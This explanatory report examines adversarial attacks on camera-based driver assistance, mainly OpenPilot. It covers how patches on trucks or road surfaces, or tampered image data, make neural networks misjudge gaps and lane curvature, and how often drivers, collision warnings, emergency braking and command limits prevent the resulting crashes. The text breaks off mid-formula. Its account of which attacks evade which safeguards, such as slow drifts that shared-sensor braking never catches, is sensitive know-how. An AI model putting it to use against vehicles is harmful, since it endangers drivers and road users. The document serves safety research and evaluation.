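# Whether human drivers and automatic emergency braking can catch adversarial attacks on camera-based driver assistance

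## How camera-based driver assistance is attacked and what stands behind it

Camera-based driver assistance steers a car and controls its speed using images from a forward-facing camera. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and keeps a distance to the lead vehicle, which is the one directly ahead in the same lane. Automated lane centering (ALC) steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. When both work together and the driver must still watch the road at all times, the system is called Level 2 driver assistance, on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of passenger cars with some form of driver assistance at over 300 million. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control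 Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 17 million, probably because its figure covers fewer kinds of system.

Both functions rely on a neural network, a program that learns from examples to turn an image into estimates such as the distance to the car ahead. An attacker can deceive the network with an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make it misread a scene and placed on a surface or in the image data. The misreading is dangerous only when it makes the car accelerate or swerve and no safeguard stops the car in time. That safeguard might be the driver, a collision warning that alerts the driver, automatic emergency braking, or a limit on the commands that the software may send. The more often these safeguards work, the less a flaw in the network matters on the road.

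Much of the evidence comes from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source Level 2 software, which owners run on a separate device connected to an ordinary car. Comma.ai's list of *Supported Cars* has 332 entries, and Zhou and colleagues report that the software has more than 10,000 active users. Researchers favour it because they can read and run its code, which they cannot do with Tesla Autopilot or Cadillac Super Cruise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it remains uncertain whether their attack would work on those two systems.

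### From camera image to command

Driver assistance works in a repeating cycle, which Zhou and colleagues describe for cruise control. The camera records an image, and the network estimates the gap to the lead vehicle and the relative speed. Some systems use only this estimate. Others, including OpenPilot on many cars, combine it with a radar measurement using a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by its expected error. A planner then computes several possible speed curves for the next stretch of driving, and the software picks the one with the lowest speed and the lowest risk. A controller turns the planned speed into throttle or brake commands. The car moves, and the camera records the next image from a new position. In OpenPilot, the network runs 20 times a second and the controller 100 times, so each camera estimate is used for five commands in a row.

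Lane centering works the same way, but with different quantities. The network estimates where the lane lines are and what curvature the car should follow. Curvature is the reciprocal of the turning radius, so a bend with a radius of 500 m has a curvature of 0.002 per metre. The system derives the steering command from the estimated curvature.

The false estimate enters at the network, which sits between the image and the planner. Suppose the true gap to the car ahead is 20 m but the network outputs 35 m. Because that gap is larger than needed, the planner sets a higher speed and the controller opens the throttle. Both are working correctly, but the estimate they rely on is wrong. Similarly, a false estimate of the lane's curvature makes the car steer towards the edge of the lane.

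A single bad frame matters little because a new estimate replaces it a twentieth of a second later. An attack has to keep the estimate wrong for long enough to move the car, even as the car's motion changes what the camera records. The error must also affect how the car drives. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network that mistakes a truck for a car, or detects it with less confidence, may still give a usable distance, in which case the planned speed hardly changes. Chen and colleagues note that only some patches cause mispredictions that lead to unsafe driving. They therefore skipped the patch and wrote false values directly into the network's output, using errors of a size that earlier attacks had achieved. Their experiments measure how well the safeguards cope once the network has been fooled, but not how often attacks succeed in fooling it.

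The effect of an attack also depends on the installation. According to Comma.ai's list, the factory system controls speed on some cars, such as the Honda Accord from 2023 on, while OpenPilot steers. If OpenPilot's network misjudges the gap to the car ahead on one of these cars, the error cannot affect the throttle.

### Attack routes and the access they need

An attacker can disturb a car's estimate of the gap to the vehicle ahead by putting a pattern on the back of that vehicle. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's car, but does need a vehicle in the right place and knowledge of the neural network. Chen and colleagues assume this knowledge comes from buying or renting a car of the same model, or from published source code. They set the range within which the pattern works at 80 m.

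An attacker can disrupt lane centering with a pattern on the road surface, which takes effect as the car drives over it. The attacker needs similar knowledge and access to a stretch of road on the victim's route. Anyone looking through the windscreen can see a pattern on a truck or on the road, but may not recognise it as a threat.

The remaining route is to alter the image data inside the car, between the camera and the network. Zhou and colleagues rank attackers by the access they have. The strongest has malicious software inside the driver assistance system and could reach a whole fleet of cars. An attacker with a wireless connection to the car's internal network can read and change data in one vehicle. The weakest can only place or project patterns in the physical world. The driver of a car with altered image data sees an ordinary road through the windscreen.

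Someone who controls the software could also send acceleration commands directly, without deceiving the network. Zhou and colleagues leave this aside, arguing that cruder interference is easier for drivers and safety systems to notice. They also assume that the safety mechanisms themselves remain trustworthy. That assumption is safe when the attack is a pattern on a truck, but much harder to justify when the attacker already has malicious software in the car, since some of those mechanisms may run on the same device.

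### What each safeguard observes and does

**The driver** observes the real road, the car's motion and any alerts, and can brake, steer or switch the system off. Level 2 assistance leaves all supervision to the driver. Kia's *Driver assistance guide* says the driver is "solely responsible" for watching the surroundings and driving safely. Comma.ai promises on its *Safety* page that the driver can always retake control with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

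A driver does not depend on the deceived camera and can respond to both a crash ahead and a drift out of the lane, but may not be paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research institute, explains in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* that staying vigilant gets harder as automation becomes more reliable, even for people who understand its limits and intend to stay focused. OpenPilot uses a cabin camera to monitor the driver for distraction, but Comma.ai warns in *Limitations* that the camera cannot always detect a tired or inattentive driver.

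Simulations replace this person with a set of rules. In both OpenPilot studies, the simulated driver responds to an alert, an unexpected acceleration, a gap of less than about a car's length, or a speed more than 10% above the proper one. The driver then brakes hard after a fixed reaction time, usually 2.5 seconds. Zhou and colleagues assume that the driver notices any of these anomalies within a hundredth of a second, before that delay begins. This assumption favors the driver, and the IIHS findings suggest that many real drivers would do worse.

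**Forward collision warning (FCW)** monitors the distance to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed, and alerts the driver when a collision is likely. It cannot slow the car, so its value depends on whether the driver is paying attention and has enough time to react. OpenPilot has its own FCW, which runs alongside the factory warning, according to Comma.ai's *Integration with Stock Features*.

**Lane departure warning (LDW)** monitors the lane lines and alerts the driver when the car is leaving its lane. According to the same notes, OpenPilot replaces the factory version with its own, so both the steering and the warning depend on OpenPilot's reading of the lane. A road pattern that shifts the estimated lines may therefore delay or suppress the alert that should reveal the attack.

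**Automatic emergency braking (AEB)** detects obstacles ahead and brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Consumer Reports' *Guide to Automatic Emergency Braking* describes its purpose as avoiding a collision or making it less severe, so a crash at lower speed can still count as a partial success in ordinary driving. AEB does not control the steering, so it can help a car that is leaving its lane only if it happens to stop the car first.

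The driver, AEB and the driving software may issue conflicting commands at the same time, and an arbitration rule decides which one the car carries out. Both OpenPilot studies give AEB the highest priority, then the driver, then the cruise control. Production cars need not follow this order. According to Tesla's Cybertruck manual, as quoted by owners in a forum thread on *Automatic Emergency Braking*, the driver can end the braking by steering sharply or accelerating hard. Braking also ends when the car no longer detects the object, so AEB depends on perception the whole time it is braking.

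**Command limits** block acceleration, braking or steering commands outside a fixed range. In OpenPilot, this check runs on panda, an interface device between the software and the car. Both studies reproduce the check with limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for deceleration. Comma.ai claims in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that, because of this check, none of the software's functional safety depends on the neural network. The claim means only that the car will not jerk the wheel or keep acting after the driver brakes. Comma.ai adds that nobody should rely on the car to take or maintain an action, and braking for a vehicle ahead is such an action.

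A command inside the permitted range can still cause a crash, because the check compares a number with a range and takes no account of the traffic. Take a car that drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 25 m behind a lead vehicle at the same speed. If a false gap produces a steady acceleration of 2 m/s², the distance that the car gains after *t* seconds is

½ × 2 × *t*² = *t*² metres.

The car closes the 25 m gap in 5 seconds and hits the lead vehicle at a relative speed of 10 m/s. Even a command of zero acceleration can cause a crash. If the lead vehicle is 40 m ahead and 10 m/s slower, a car that holds its speed reaches it in 4 seconds.

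The braking limit protects against needless hard stops but also restricts the software's ability to recover. Braking from a closing speed of 15 m/s to zero takes about 32 m at 3.5 m/s², compared with 14 m in a hard stop on a dry road at 8 m/s². Comma.ai therefore warns that OpenPilot's cruise control may fail to stop in time when a vehicle ahead stops quickly.

Steering leaves the driver even less time to react. According to Comma.ai, the strongest permitted steering moves the car 1 m sideways in 0.9 seconds. A 1.8 m wide car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on either side, so a permitted command can bring it to the line in less than a second. Comma.ai says it aims for the car never to change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely, but a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would be too late to keep this car in its lane.

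### Three arrangements of automatic braking

The OpenPilot studies compare three arrangements of AEB, and every result on forward collisions depends on which one is used. In the first, AEB is switched off and the driver has to prevent the crash. Zhou and colleagues also switch off the forward collision warning in this setting. Shared-sensor AEB uses the same camera data as the driving function, so the attack affects it too. In the earlier example, it would calculate with a gap of 35 m when the real gap is 20 m, and would brake late or not at all. Independent-sensor AEB uses a sensor that the attack does not reach, so it calculates with the true gap.

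Real cars do not always fit one of these descriptions. Zhou and colleagues looked up ten models that OpenPilot supports and found that AEB uses both camera and radar in seven of them. If the system takes a weighted average of the two, part of the camera's error remains in the result. AEB's independence also depends on the attack route. OpenPilot's device has its own camera, so altering image data inside the device does not affect a separate factory camera. Both cameras see a pattern on the back of a truck, but whether it deceives both probably depends on how similar their networks are, since an attacker computes such a pattern for a particular network.

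The switched-off case can arise in practice because some cars lose their factory AEB when the owner installs OpenPilot. An older edition of the project's README, *What is openpilot?*, warned owners of certain Toyotas that to let OpenPilot control the speed, they had to disconnect a factory computer called the Driver Support Unit, which disabled AEB. Comma.ai says in its integration notes that OpenPilot should preserve AEB and the other factory functions. Both statements can be true if the loss affects only particular models and ways of installing the device. Both research teams treat it as a real possibility on the road.

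### How studies count success and prevention

The attack success rate is the share of runs that end in the crash the attacker wants. For Zhou and colleagues, that means a collision with the lead vehicle or a gap that has shrunk to zero. The prevention rate is the share of runs that would crash without safeguards and do not crash with them. If *N*₀ runs crash without safeguards and *N*₁ of those still crash with them, then

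prevention rate = (*N*₀ − *N*₁) / *N*₀.

Suppose an attack causes 500 crashes in 1,000 unprotected runs, and 100 of these still happen with the safeguards on. The attack success rate falls from 50% to 10%, and the prevention rate is 80%. The success rate with safeguards and the prevention rate add up to 100% only if every unprotected run ends in a crash or the safeguards prevent every crash. If the attack is weak, a prevention rate of 100% can also be based on only a few crashes.

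The figures also depend on what counts as a crash. Chen and colleagues count leaving the lane as an accident, as well as hitting the vehicle ahead, so a run in which the car avoids that vehicle but leaves its lane does not count as a prevented accident. In both studies the runs begin in situations that the American road safety regulator has identified as high-risk, with an attack ready to start, so the rates do not measure the chance of a crash on an ordinary journey.

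Most early attack papers reported success without testing the full set of safeguards. Zhou and colleagues compare nine earlier attacks. Five were tested with neither a driver nor AEB and its warning, one with warning and braking but no driver, one with braking alone, and two with a driver but no AEB. Chen and colleagues list six works, some of which concern other kinds of attack, and find none that combined AEB with a driver. Both teams chose their comparisons to show the gap their own work fills, and three of the nine attacks in the longer list concern Level 4 cars, which do not rely on a supervising driver. The omission matters more for Level 2 cars, because the success rate in a test without these safeguards is close to an upper limit on the same attack's success against a car with an attentive driver and working AEB.

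## How much time a warning, a driver and the brakes need

A safeguard prevents a crash only if it acts while the car still has room to slow down or steer back. In both OpenPilot studies, the simulated collision warning and automatic braking choose their moment by the time to collision (TTC):

TTC = gap to the lead vehicle / closing speed.

A car that is 40 m behind another vehicle and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. If neither vehicle changes speed, the TTC falls by one second every second. A car following at the same speed has no finite TTC, however small the gap, so a system that relies on TTC alone does not react to tailgating.

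### Thresholds for warning and braking

The warning sounds when the TTC falls below the time that a driver needs to react and then stop the car:

warning threshold = reaction time + *V* / driver's braking rate,

where *V* is the car's own speed. Zhou and colleagues use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a braking rate of 4.5 m/s². If the TTC keeps falling, AEB brakes in three stages: at 90% of full force below *V*/3.8, at 95% below *V*/5.8 and at 100% below *V*/9.8. Each threshold is the time the car would take to stop at that many metres per second squared.

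These thresholds leave a generous margin. They allow for a complete stop, but a car behind a moving vehicle only has to slow to that vehicle's speed. Even with a stationary obstacle, the first stage begins at a distance of *V*²/3.8, where steady braking at 1.9 m/s² is enough to stop in time. Zhou and colleagues tested their version without any attack in five approaches to stationary or slow vehicles at 20 to 58 km/h, running each approach 100 times. The system prevented every collision and took an average of 1.68 seconds to stop the car.

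The calculations below use *V*/3.8 as the threshold for the first braking stage, following Chen and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues print *V*/2.8, which is probably a misprint. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s), *V*/2.8 gives a braking threshold of 9.6 seconds and the warning formula gives 8.5 seconds, so the car would brake before it warned the driver. The same would happen at any speed above about 41 mph, but in both papers the warning is supposed to come first.

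With that value and constant speeds, the first braking stage begins 2.5 + *V*/4.5 − *V*/3.8 seconds after the warning. This delay is 1.6 seconds at 50 mph and less than 2.5 seconds at any speed, so a simulated driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond to the warning never brakes before an AEB that uses the same data. The driver matters mainly when AEB is off, or when some other sign, such as an unexpected acceleration, prompts a response before the warning does.

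### A fast approach and a slow drift

In the attacks that Chen and colleagues simulated, the camera overstates the gap by 10 m while the true gap is more than 25 m, by 15 m between 25 and 20 m, and by 38 m below 20 m. The table combines these errors with the thresholds above to show when a deceived system would still react. Its results come from a separate calculation using the published formulas and do not appear in either paper. The calculation assumes that the lead vehicle is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), that both vehicles hold their speed until the brakes come on, and that the system knows the true closing speed.

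| Speed of the car | Data used by warning and AEB | True gap at warning | True gap at first braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | Correct (independent sensor) | 67 m | 53 m |
| 50 mph | Deceived (shared sensor) | 57 m | 43 m |
| 35 mph | Correct (independent sensor) | 13 m | 9 m |
| 35 mph | Deceived (shared sensor) | no warning | no braking |

At 50 mph the car closes on the lead vehicle at 8.9 m/s, and the thresholds are 7.5 seconds for the warning and 5.9 seconds for the first braking stage. The camera overestimates the distance by 10 m, so the system warns and brakes 10 m late, which is still early enough. If full braking is 8 m/s², as in a hard stop on a dry road, the first stage needs about 6 m to slow the car to the lead vehicle's speed, and 43 m remain when it begins.

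At 35 mph the car closes in at only 2.2 m/s. An independent sensor would trigger the warning at 13 m and the brakes at 9 m. As the true gap shrinks from 20 m to zero, the deceived camera's estimate falls only from 58 m to 38 m, so at contact the estimated time to collision (TTC) is still 17 seconds. The camera's smallest estimate during the approach is 35 m, or 15.7 seconds, which is above the 6-second warning threshold at this speed.

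The difference arises because an error in metres becomes an error in seconds when the system divides it by the closing speed:

error in TTC = error in gap / closing speed.

An error of 10 m adds 1.1 seconds to the TTC in the fast approach and 4.5 seconds in the slow one, so a deceived system is more likely to miss a slow approach. With the lead vehicle at 30 mph, the deceived system never brakes if the car is travelling below about 45 mph, and never warns the driver below about 42 mph.

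Real attacks make the car speed up, so constant speeds are a simplification. If the car starts 20 m behind the lead vehicle while both are travelling at 30 mph, and then accelerates at 0.5 m/s², it reaches the lead vehicle after about 9 seconds at a relative speed of 4.5 m/s (10 mph), and the deceived system gives no warning. At 2 m/s², the most that the command limits allow, the car reaches the lead vehicle after 4.5 seconds at twice that relative speed. The deceived system does not warn the driver until the gap is about 9 m, or brake until it is about 5 m.

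A fast approach can also turn into a slow one. After AEB has matched the lead vehicle's speed and released the brakes, the cruise control is still acting on a false gap and may close in again, more slowly. Zhou and colleagues observed a related effect with an independent camera. Their attack changed the car's motion so gradually that AEB started late, sometimes too late to prevent the crash.

A collision at a 5 mph difference in speed may only dent a bumper, though contact at highway speed can also make a driver lose control. The OpenPilot studies still count such a collision as a crash, so a success rate alone doesn't show how severe the crashes were.

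The slow drift also triggers the simulated driver's following-distance rule too late to prevent a collision. At 35 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4.5 m/s² has to start reacting while the gap is at least 6 m, but the rule applies only once the gap is less than a car's length. If that length is 4.5 m, the collision comes 2 seconds later, before the simulated driver brakes. An attentive person would see the gap shrink from 20 m to nothing over 9 seconds and would probably react sooner, so the rule may underestimate attentive drivers, though it overestimates distracted ones.

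### The time available when the attack steers the car

Attacks on steering leave far less time. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested a pattern on the road surface against OpenPilot's lane centering. They used 40 ten-second clips from real drives, half on highways and half on local roads, and ran two attacks on each, one to steer the car left and one to steer it right. They used a model of the car's motion to calculate where each steering command would take the car and what the camera would see next.

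An attack counted as successful if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds. The team's reference car, a Toyota RAV4 measured including its mirrors, has 0.735 m to spare on each side in a standard highway lane and 0.285 m in a narrower local one. In successful runs, the car reached the line in 0.89 seconds on average. That average hardly changed when the researchers made the pattern fainter or more visible.

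*Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, a follow-up by the same group (Sato, Shen and colleagues), divides the 2.5-second reaction time into 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 seconds to act on it. An odd-looking road surface might make drivers more alert, but the researchers reason that this can shorten only the perception time. The attack takes effect about one second before the car reaches the line, so a driver who needs 0.75 seconds to act has about 0.25 seconds to perceive the hazard. If the car reaches the line in the measured average of 0.89 seconds, the driver has 0.14 seconds to perceive it.

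A driver can gain time by reacting to the pattern before the car starts to swerve. Someone who needs 2.5 seconds to react has to begin 1.6 seconds before the swerve, or 47 m earlier at 65 mph. A weaker attack also gives the driver more time. When the researchers covered less of the road, the car's average time to reach the line rose to as much as 1.63 seconds, and the attack's success rate fell to 76%. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds might just catch that version.

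A car can cross the lane line without crashing. If it covers the 0.735 m to the line on a highway in 0.89 seconds, with a steady sideways acceleration, it crosses at a sideways speed of about 1.7 m/s. Even if it drifts no faster after that, 2.5 seconds after the drift began it is 3.4 m from the middle of its lane, almost entirely in the next lane or off the road. This figure is rough because the average of 0.89 seconds also includes the local roads. The outcome then depends on whether there is another vehicle, a barrier or nothing in that space.

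### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

Both the forward-collision studies and the steering studies treat 2.5 seconds as the reaction time of an average driver. California's handbook for commercial drivers gives an average of 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to respond, or 2.5 to 2.75 seconds in total. British guidance and the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues explain in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that they took the lowest of these values so as not to exaggerate the attack.

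That was the cautious choice among handbooks, which err on the long side because a driver who overestimates their reaction time keeps a larger distance and is safer. In an attack study, however, an overestimate makes drivers look helpless more often than they are.

Road engineers use the same number for a different purpose. They calculate the stopping sight distance, which is the length of road that a driver must be able to see in order to stop before an obstacle:

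stopping sight distance = *V* × reaction time + *V*² / (2 × braking rate).

Reaction time here ends when the driver steps on the brake pedal. The National Academies' *Key Components of Sight Distance* divides reaction time into seeing the obstacle, recognising what it means, deciding what to do and moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) puts the total at 2.5 seconds in its design manual, the Green Book. State manuals such as the Texas Department of Transportation's *Stopping Sight Distance* use the same figure.

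The 1994 edition of the AASHTO text, which the University of Idaho reproduces for its students, discusses a reasonable reaction time for a below-average driver. A road designed only for the average driver would leave about half of the people on it too little distance to stop.

Much of the support for the 2.5-second figure comes from a field study that Johansson and Rumar published in 1971. According to Corada's *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety*, they measured 321 drivers who expected to brake and found a mean reaction time of 0.66 seconds. About 10% of the drivers took 1.5 seconds or longer. When drivers did not expect to brake, their times rose by about 1 second. Adding that second to 1.5 seconds gives 2.5 seconds.

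Corada reports AASHTO's conclusion that 2.5 seconds exceeds the 90th percentile of driver reaction times, meaning that more than nine in ten drivers react faster. Trafitec's *Nordic Human Factors Guidelines Reaktionstid* (2023), a Danish review, puts it at the 85th to 90th percentile for unexpected situations. Either way, 2.5 seconds describes a slow driver. Trafitec lists shorter times in two national standards: 2.0 seconds in Germany, and in Finland 2.0 seconds outside towns and a minimum of 1.5 seconds in town traffic up to 80 km/h.

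Measured average response times are much lower. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports four braking experiments that found a mean of about 1.1 seconds when an object appeared unexpectedly. The American Federal Highway Administration gives a normal range of about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, depending on alertness, fatigue, alcohol and age. It also estimates that the mean driver needs 235 feet (72 m) of visible road at 50 mph, compared with the 425 feet (130 m) that the AASHTO criteria require.

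The standard is under review. *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance* (Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes its reaction times and braking rates as conservative and based on data from the late 1990s. A project presented in a Transportation Research Board webinar aimed to update the 2018 edition of the Green Book. A lower design reaction time would make 2.5 seconds harder to defend as an average, though it would not change how people drive.

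### What a single reaction time leaves out

The error affects the steering and braking cases differently. In the steering attack, the car reaches the line after 0.89 seconds, so even a driver with the measured mean reaction time of 1.1 seconds would be too late to keep it in its lane. But that driver would begin to steer back when the car was about 0.35 m over the line, compared with about 2.7 m for a driver who takes 2.5 seconds. The claim that drivers cannot keep the car in its lane therefore still holds with the shorter reaction time, but the claim that they cannot prevent a collision is much weaker, unless something is right beside the lane.

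For forward collisions, the assumed reaction time can determine whether a driver is able to respond in time. Zhou and colleagues measured 1.5 to 2.2 seconds between the warning and the impact in a test with a real car, and concluded that a driver would have had too little time. A driver who reacts in 1.1 seconds would still have 0.4 to 1.1 seconds to brake, which would at least soften the impact. In the road-pattern test by Sato and colleagues, the warning did not always come. When it did, it came on average 0.46 seconds before the collision, which is too late for a driver with any plausible reaction time to respond.

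Replacing 2.5 with 1.1 would not solve the problem, because any single number treats all drivers as identical. If a crash leaves *T* seconds in which to react, the share of drivers who manage it is

share who react in time = *F*(*T*),

where *F*(*T*) is the proportion of drivers whose reaction time is *T* or less. A fixed reaction time turns this gradual curve into a step. With 2.5 seconds, every driver fails when *T* is 2.4 and every driver succeeds when *T* is 2.6.

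Assuming that every driver reacts in the average time overstates the danger of fast attacks and understates the danger of slow ones, which only the slowest drivers miss. If nine drivers react in 1.5 seconds and a tenth takes 11.5 because he is looking at his phone, their average is 2.5 seconds. When an attack leaves 2 seconds to react, only the tenth driver is late, but the average implies that all ten are. When it leaves 3 seconds, he is still late, but the average implies that nobody is.

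Johansson and Rumar's results show such a tail. The slowest tenth of drivers took more than twice the mean time to react, even though they knew they would have to brake. Age does not obviously explain these slow reactions. In one of the four on-road experiments in *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection*, at stop-controlled junctions, older drivers reacted no more slowly than younger ones. Attention and fatigue are more likely causes, and both vary in the same person from minute to minute.

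Chen and colleagues recognise that fixed rules may misrepresent how drivers behave, so they reran their attacks with reaction times from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds. The driver generally prevented fewer accidents as reaction time increased, though not at every step. The upper limit comes from a University of Idaho course page, according to which an alert driver may react in less than a second and others may need up to 3.5 seconds. Those times are counted from when the driver recognises the hazard, so they exclude the time needed to notice it. Each rerun gives every driver the same reaction time. The reruns show how sensitive the result is to reaction time, but estimating a prevention rate for real traffic would require weighting them by how common each reaction time is.

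The braking experiments also differ from the task of supervising Level 2 assistance. The participants were driving the car themselves, and the hazard appeared suddenly. One of the tests with older drivers used a crash barrel that rolled towards the road. A gap that shrinks by 2 m every second does not appear suddenly, and a driver may take far longer than 1.75 seconds to notice it. Sato and colleagues add that their figure describes braking, not steering. They apply it to steering because a driver whose car steers itself is as passive at the wheel as an ordinary driver is at the brake pedal, and they expect people who rely on automation to react even more slowly. Takeover experiments with supervising drivers support that expectation, so 2.5 seconds may be too long for an alert driver with both hands on the wheel and too short for one who has stopped watching.

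## Simulated attacks on cruise control

An attack that makes a car speed up gently can take many seconds to cause a crash, longer than even a slow driver needs to react. The outcome then depends on whether the driver or the braking system detects the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested this for cruise control in simulation. The simulated driver follows different rules in their December 2023 preprint and the revised version published in August 2025.

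### The simulated drives

The researchers ran OpenPilot 0.8.9 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that the software's commands moved the car and so changed what the camera saw next. The simulated car, a 2016 Honda Civic, traveled at 60 mph in clear weather on a dry highway with bends and straight stretches. A lead vehicle 75 m ahead held 35 mph, held 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph or sped up from 35 to 50 mph. Each run lasted 50 seconds, and the team ran each attack 1,000 times across the four situations.

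The attack alters image data inside the car, changing the part of the picture that shows the lead vehicle so that the network overestimates the gap. It starts only when the gap is shorter than two to three seconds of driving and the car is faster than the vehicle ahead. In a related series with different camera heights and starting distances, the cruise control first settled at a safe distance, and the car did not begin closing in until 25 to 30 seconds into the run. These crashes therefore probably resemble the slow drift described earlier more than a fast approach at 60 mph.

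The driver and the command limits were active in every test with safeguards. The researchers repeated these tests with AEB off, with shared-sensor AEB and with independent-sensor AEB, which used a separate camera. They calibrated the safeguards beforehand to keep them from responding without cause.

### What makes an attack strong enough

Without safeguards, a random pattern caused a crash in 0.7% of runs, a standard gradient method in 53.4% and the team's own optimised attack in 100%. A gradient method calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's output, then adjusts the pixels over several rounds. The standard method failed in the other runs mainly because it had time for only a few rounds before the next camera image arrived. The optimised attack carries its pattern over from one image to the next, so the error can keep growing as the car drives. In an earlier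 version of the paper, a simpler method that adjusted the pixels only once per image caused crashes in 16.2% of runs.

The size of the error explains much of this difference. The researchers added the patterns to 200 videos from a Californian highway and measured how much the network's estimate of the gap changed. When the true gap was less than 20 m, the random pattern shifted the estimate by an average of 0.7 m, the single-round method by 6.8 m and the optimised attack by 18.7 m. An error of 0.7 m makes little difference when cruise control normally stays more than 4 m behind the vehicle ahead. The optimised attack's effect was largest at close range and fell to 3.7 m beyond 80 m, probably because a distant vehicle fills so little of the picture.

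When the team started the optimised attack at a random moment and ran it for 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, only 3.5% of runs ended in a crash. The researchers attribute this to poor timing, but the short duration probably contributed. Even at the maximum permitted acceleration of 2 m/s², a car gains only about 6 m on the vehicle ahead in 2.5 seconds. An attacker can't time a printed pattern on the back of a truck to a critical moment either, although the pattern can stay in view for much longer.

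The researchers added a simulated radar and combined its measurements with the camera's using a Kalman filter. This reduced the error in the gap but did not prevent the collisions. The researchers suggest that the filter treated the false camera values as ordinary measurement noise, because the attack kept its changes within the range of error that the filter expects.

They also tried to remove the pattern by processing each image before passing it to the network. JPEG compression and reducing the range of colours stopped the attack at some settings, but at those settings the car also crashed when the images had no pattern. Adding noise or smoothing the image made the network worse at detecting the lead vehicle and left the attack's success rate at 100%.

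### What the safeguards prevented

Together, the driver and the command limits prevented every crash from the two weaker attacks and about one in six from the optimised attack.

| Attack | Success rate without safeguards | Driver and command limits, AEB off | Driver, command limits and shared-sensor AEB | Driver, command limits and independent-sensor AEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
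| Standard gradient method | 53.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised attack | 100% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 48.7% |

The 100% prevention rate for the random pattern is based on only seven crashes, compared with 534 for the gradient method. The random pattern also triggered a safeguard in about a quarter of runs, even though fewer than one run in a hundred would have ended in a crash. On a real road, many of these responses would be false alarms or needless braking.

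Shared-sensor AEB made no difference to the optimised attack's success rate. This fits the earlier calculation for a slow approach, in which a deceived AEB never braked. An independent camera raised the number of prevented crashes from 174 to 513 in 1,000 runs. At least one safeguard responded in all 1,000 runs, so in the remaining 487 the response came too late or was not enough.

### Why AEB with an independent camera came too late

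Zhou and colleagues attribute these late responses to the gradual change in the car's motion. The first braking stage begins at a time to collision of *V*/3.8, so

true gap when braking begins = closing speed × *V* / 3.8.

A car that closes in slowly gets nearer to the vehicle ahead before AEB starts to brake. Suppose a car is 30 m behind another, both travelling at 35 mph, when the attack begins. If the attack makes the following car accelerate at 2 m/s², AEB with accurate data begins to brake after about 2 seconds, when the gap is 25 m. At 0.2 m/s², it begins after 13 seconds, when the gap is 13 m.

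But 13 m is still more than enough room to brake. The car is then closing at 2.6 m/s, and braking hard, at 8 m/s², would remove that difference before the gap shrank by half a metre. With accurate data and immediate braking, the formula leaves at least four times the necessary distance whenever the lead vehicle is moving forward. The gradual change can explain why AEB starts late, but it cannot by itself explain 487 crashes.

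Measurement errors may account for some of them. The cruise control eases off as the false gap approaches its target, so the car may cover the last few metres very slowly. At a closing speed of 0.2 m/s, AEB would begin to brake at a gap of about 0.8 m. In an example without an attack, the combined camera and radar estimate had a typical error of 0.81 m at close range, about the same as that gap. Errors in the closing speed would have a similar effect. If the car is closing at 1 m/s but the system measures 0.5 m/s, AEB would start braking at half the intended distance.

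The cruise control may also resume its approach after AEB releases the brakes. Either problem would depend on how the team built its AEB, so the 48.7% is weak evidence about independent-sensor AEB in general. Chen and colleagues report that independent-sensor AEB prevented 100% of forward collisions in their own simulation.

### What the simulated driver notices

The simulated driver can also respond to a visible disturbance in the camera image on OpenPilot's screen. By default, it does so when pixels in the altered area change by an average of more than 15% of their full range. The optimised attack changed no pixel by more than about 1.5%, so it could never trigger this response.

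The team then made the simulated driver more sensitive. The attack's success rate fell substantially only when the driver noticed changes of 1% or 0.5%, dropping to 20.4% and zero respectively. Few real drivers could notice such small changes. They would have to watch the screen instead of the road, and the faintest patterns were almost impossible to see in the team's visibility study with 30 people.

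The driver in the preprint did not react to an unsafe following distance, and the published version added a rule for it.

| AEB setting | Prevention rate in the preprint | Prevention rate in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 17.4% |
| Shared sensor | 10.4% | 17.4% |
| Independent sensor | 51.3% | 51.3% |

The added rule probably caused the change, since the optimised attack crashed the car in every unprotected run in both versions. With AEB off, the preprint's driver prevented none of 1,000 crashes. A different reaction time would probably have made little difference, because as the gap closed the car apparently did nothing that the driver's rules treated as a sign of danger.

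The rule makes no difference with an independent camera, presumably because the collision warning alerts the driver before the gap becomes that small. Shared-sensor AEB prevented 104 crashes in the preprint, but in the published version it added nothing to what the driver achieved alone. The driver probably now prevents those crashes.

Even the added rule can apply too late, as in the earlier example of a slow drift at 35 mph. With the same car length, reaction time and braking rate, the driver can prevent a collision only if

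2.5 × *c* + *c*² / (2 × 4.5) < 4.5,

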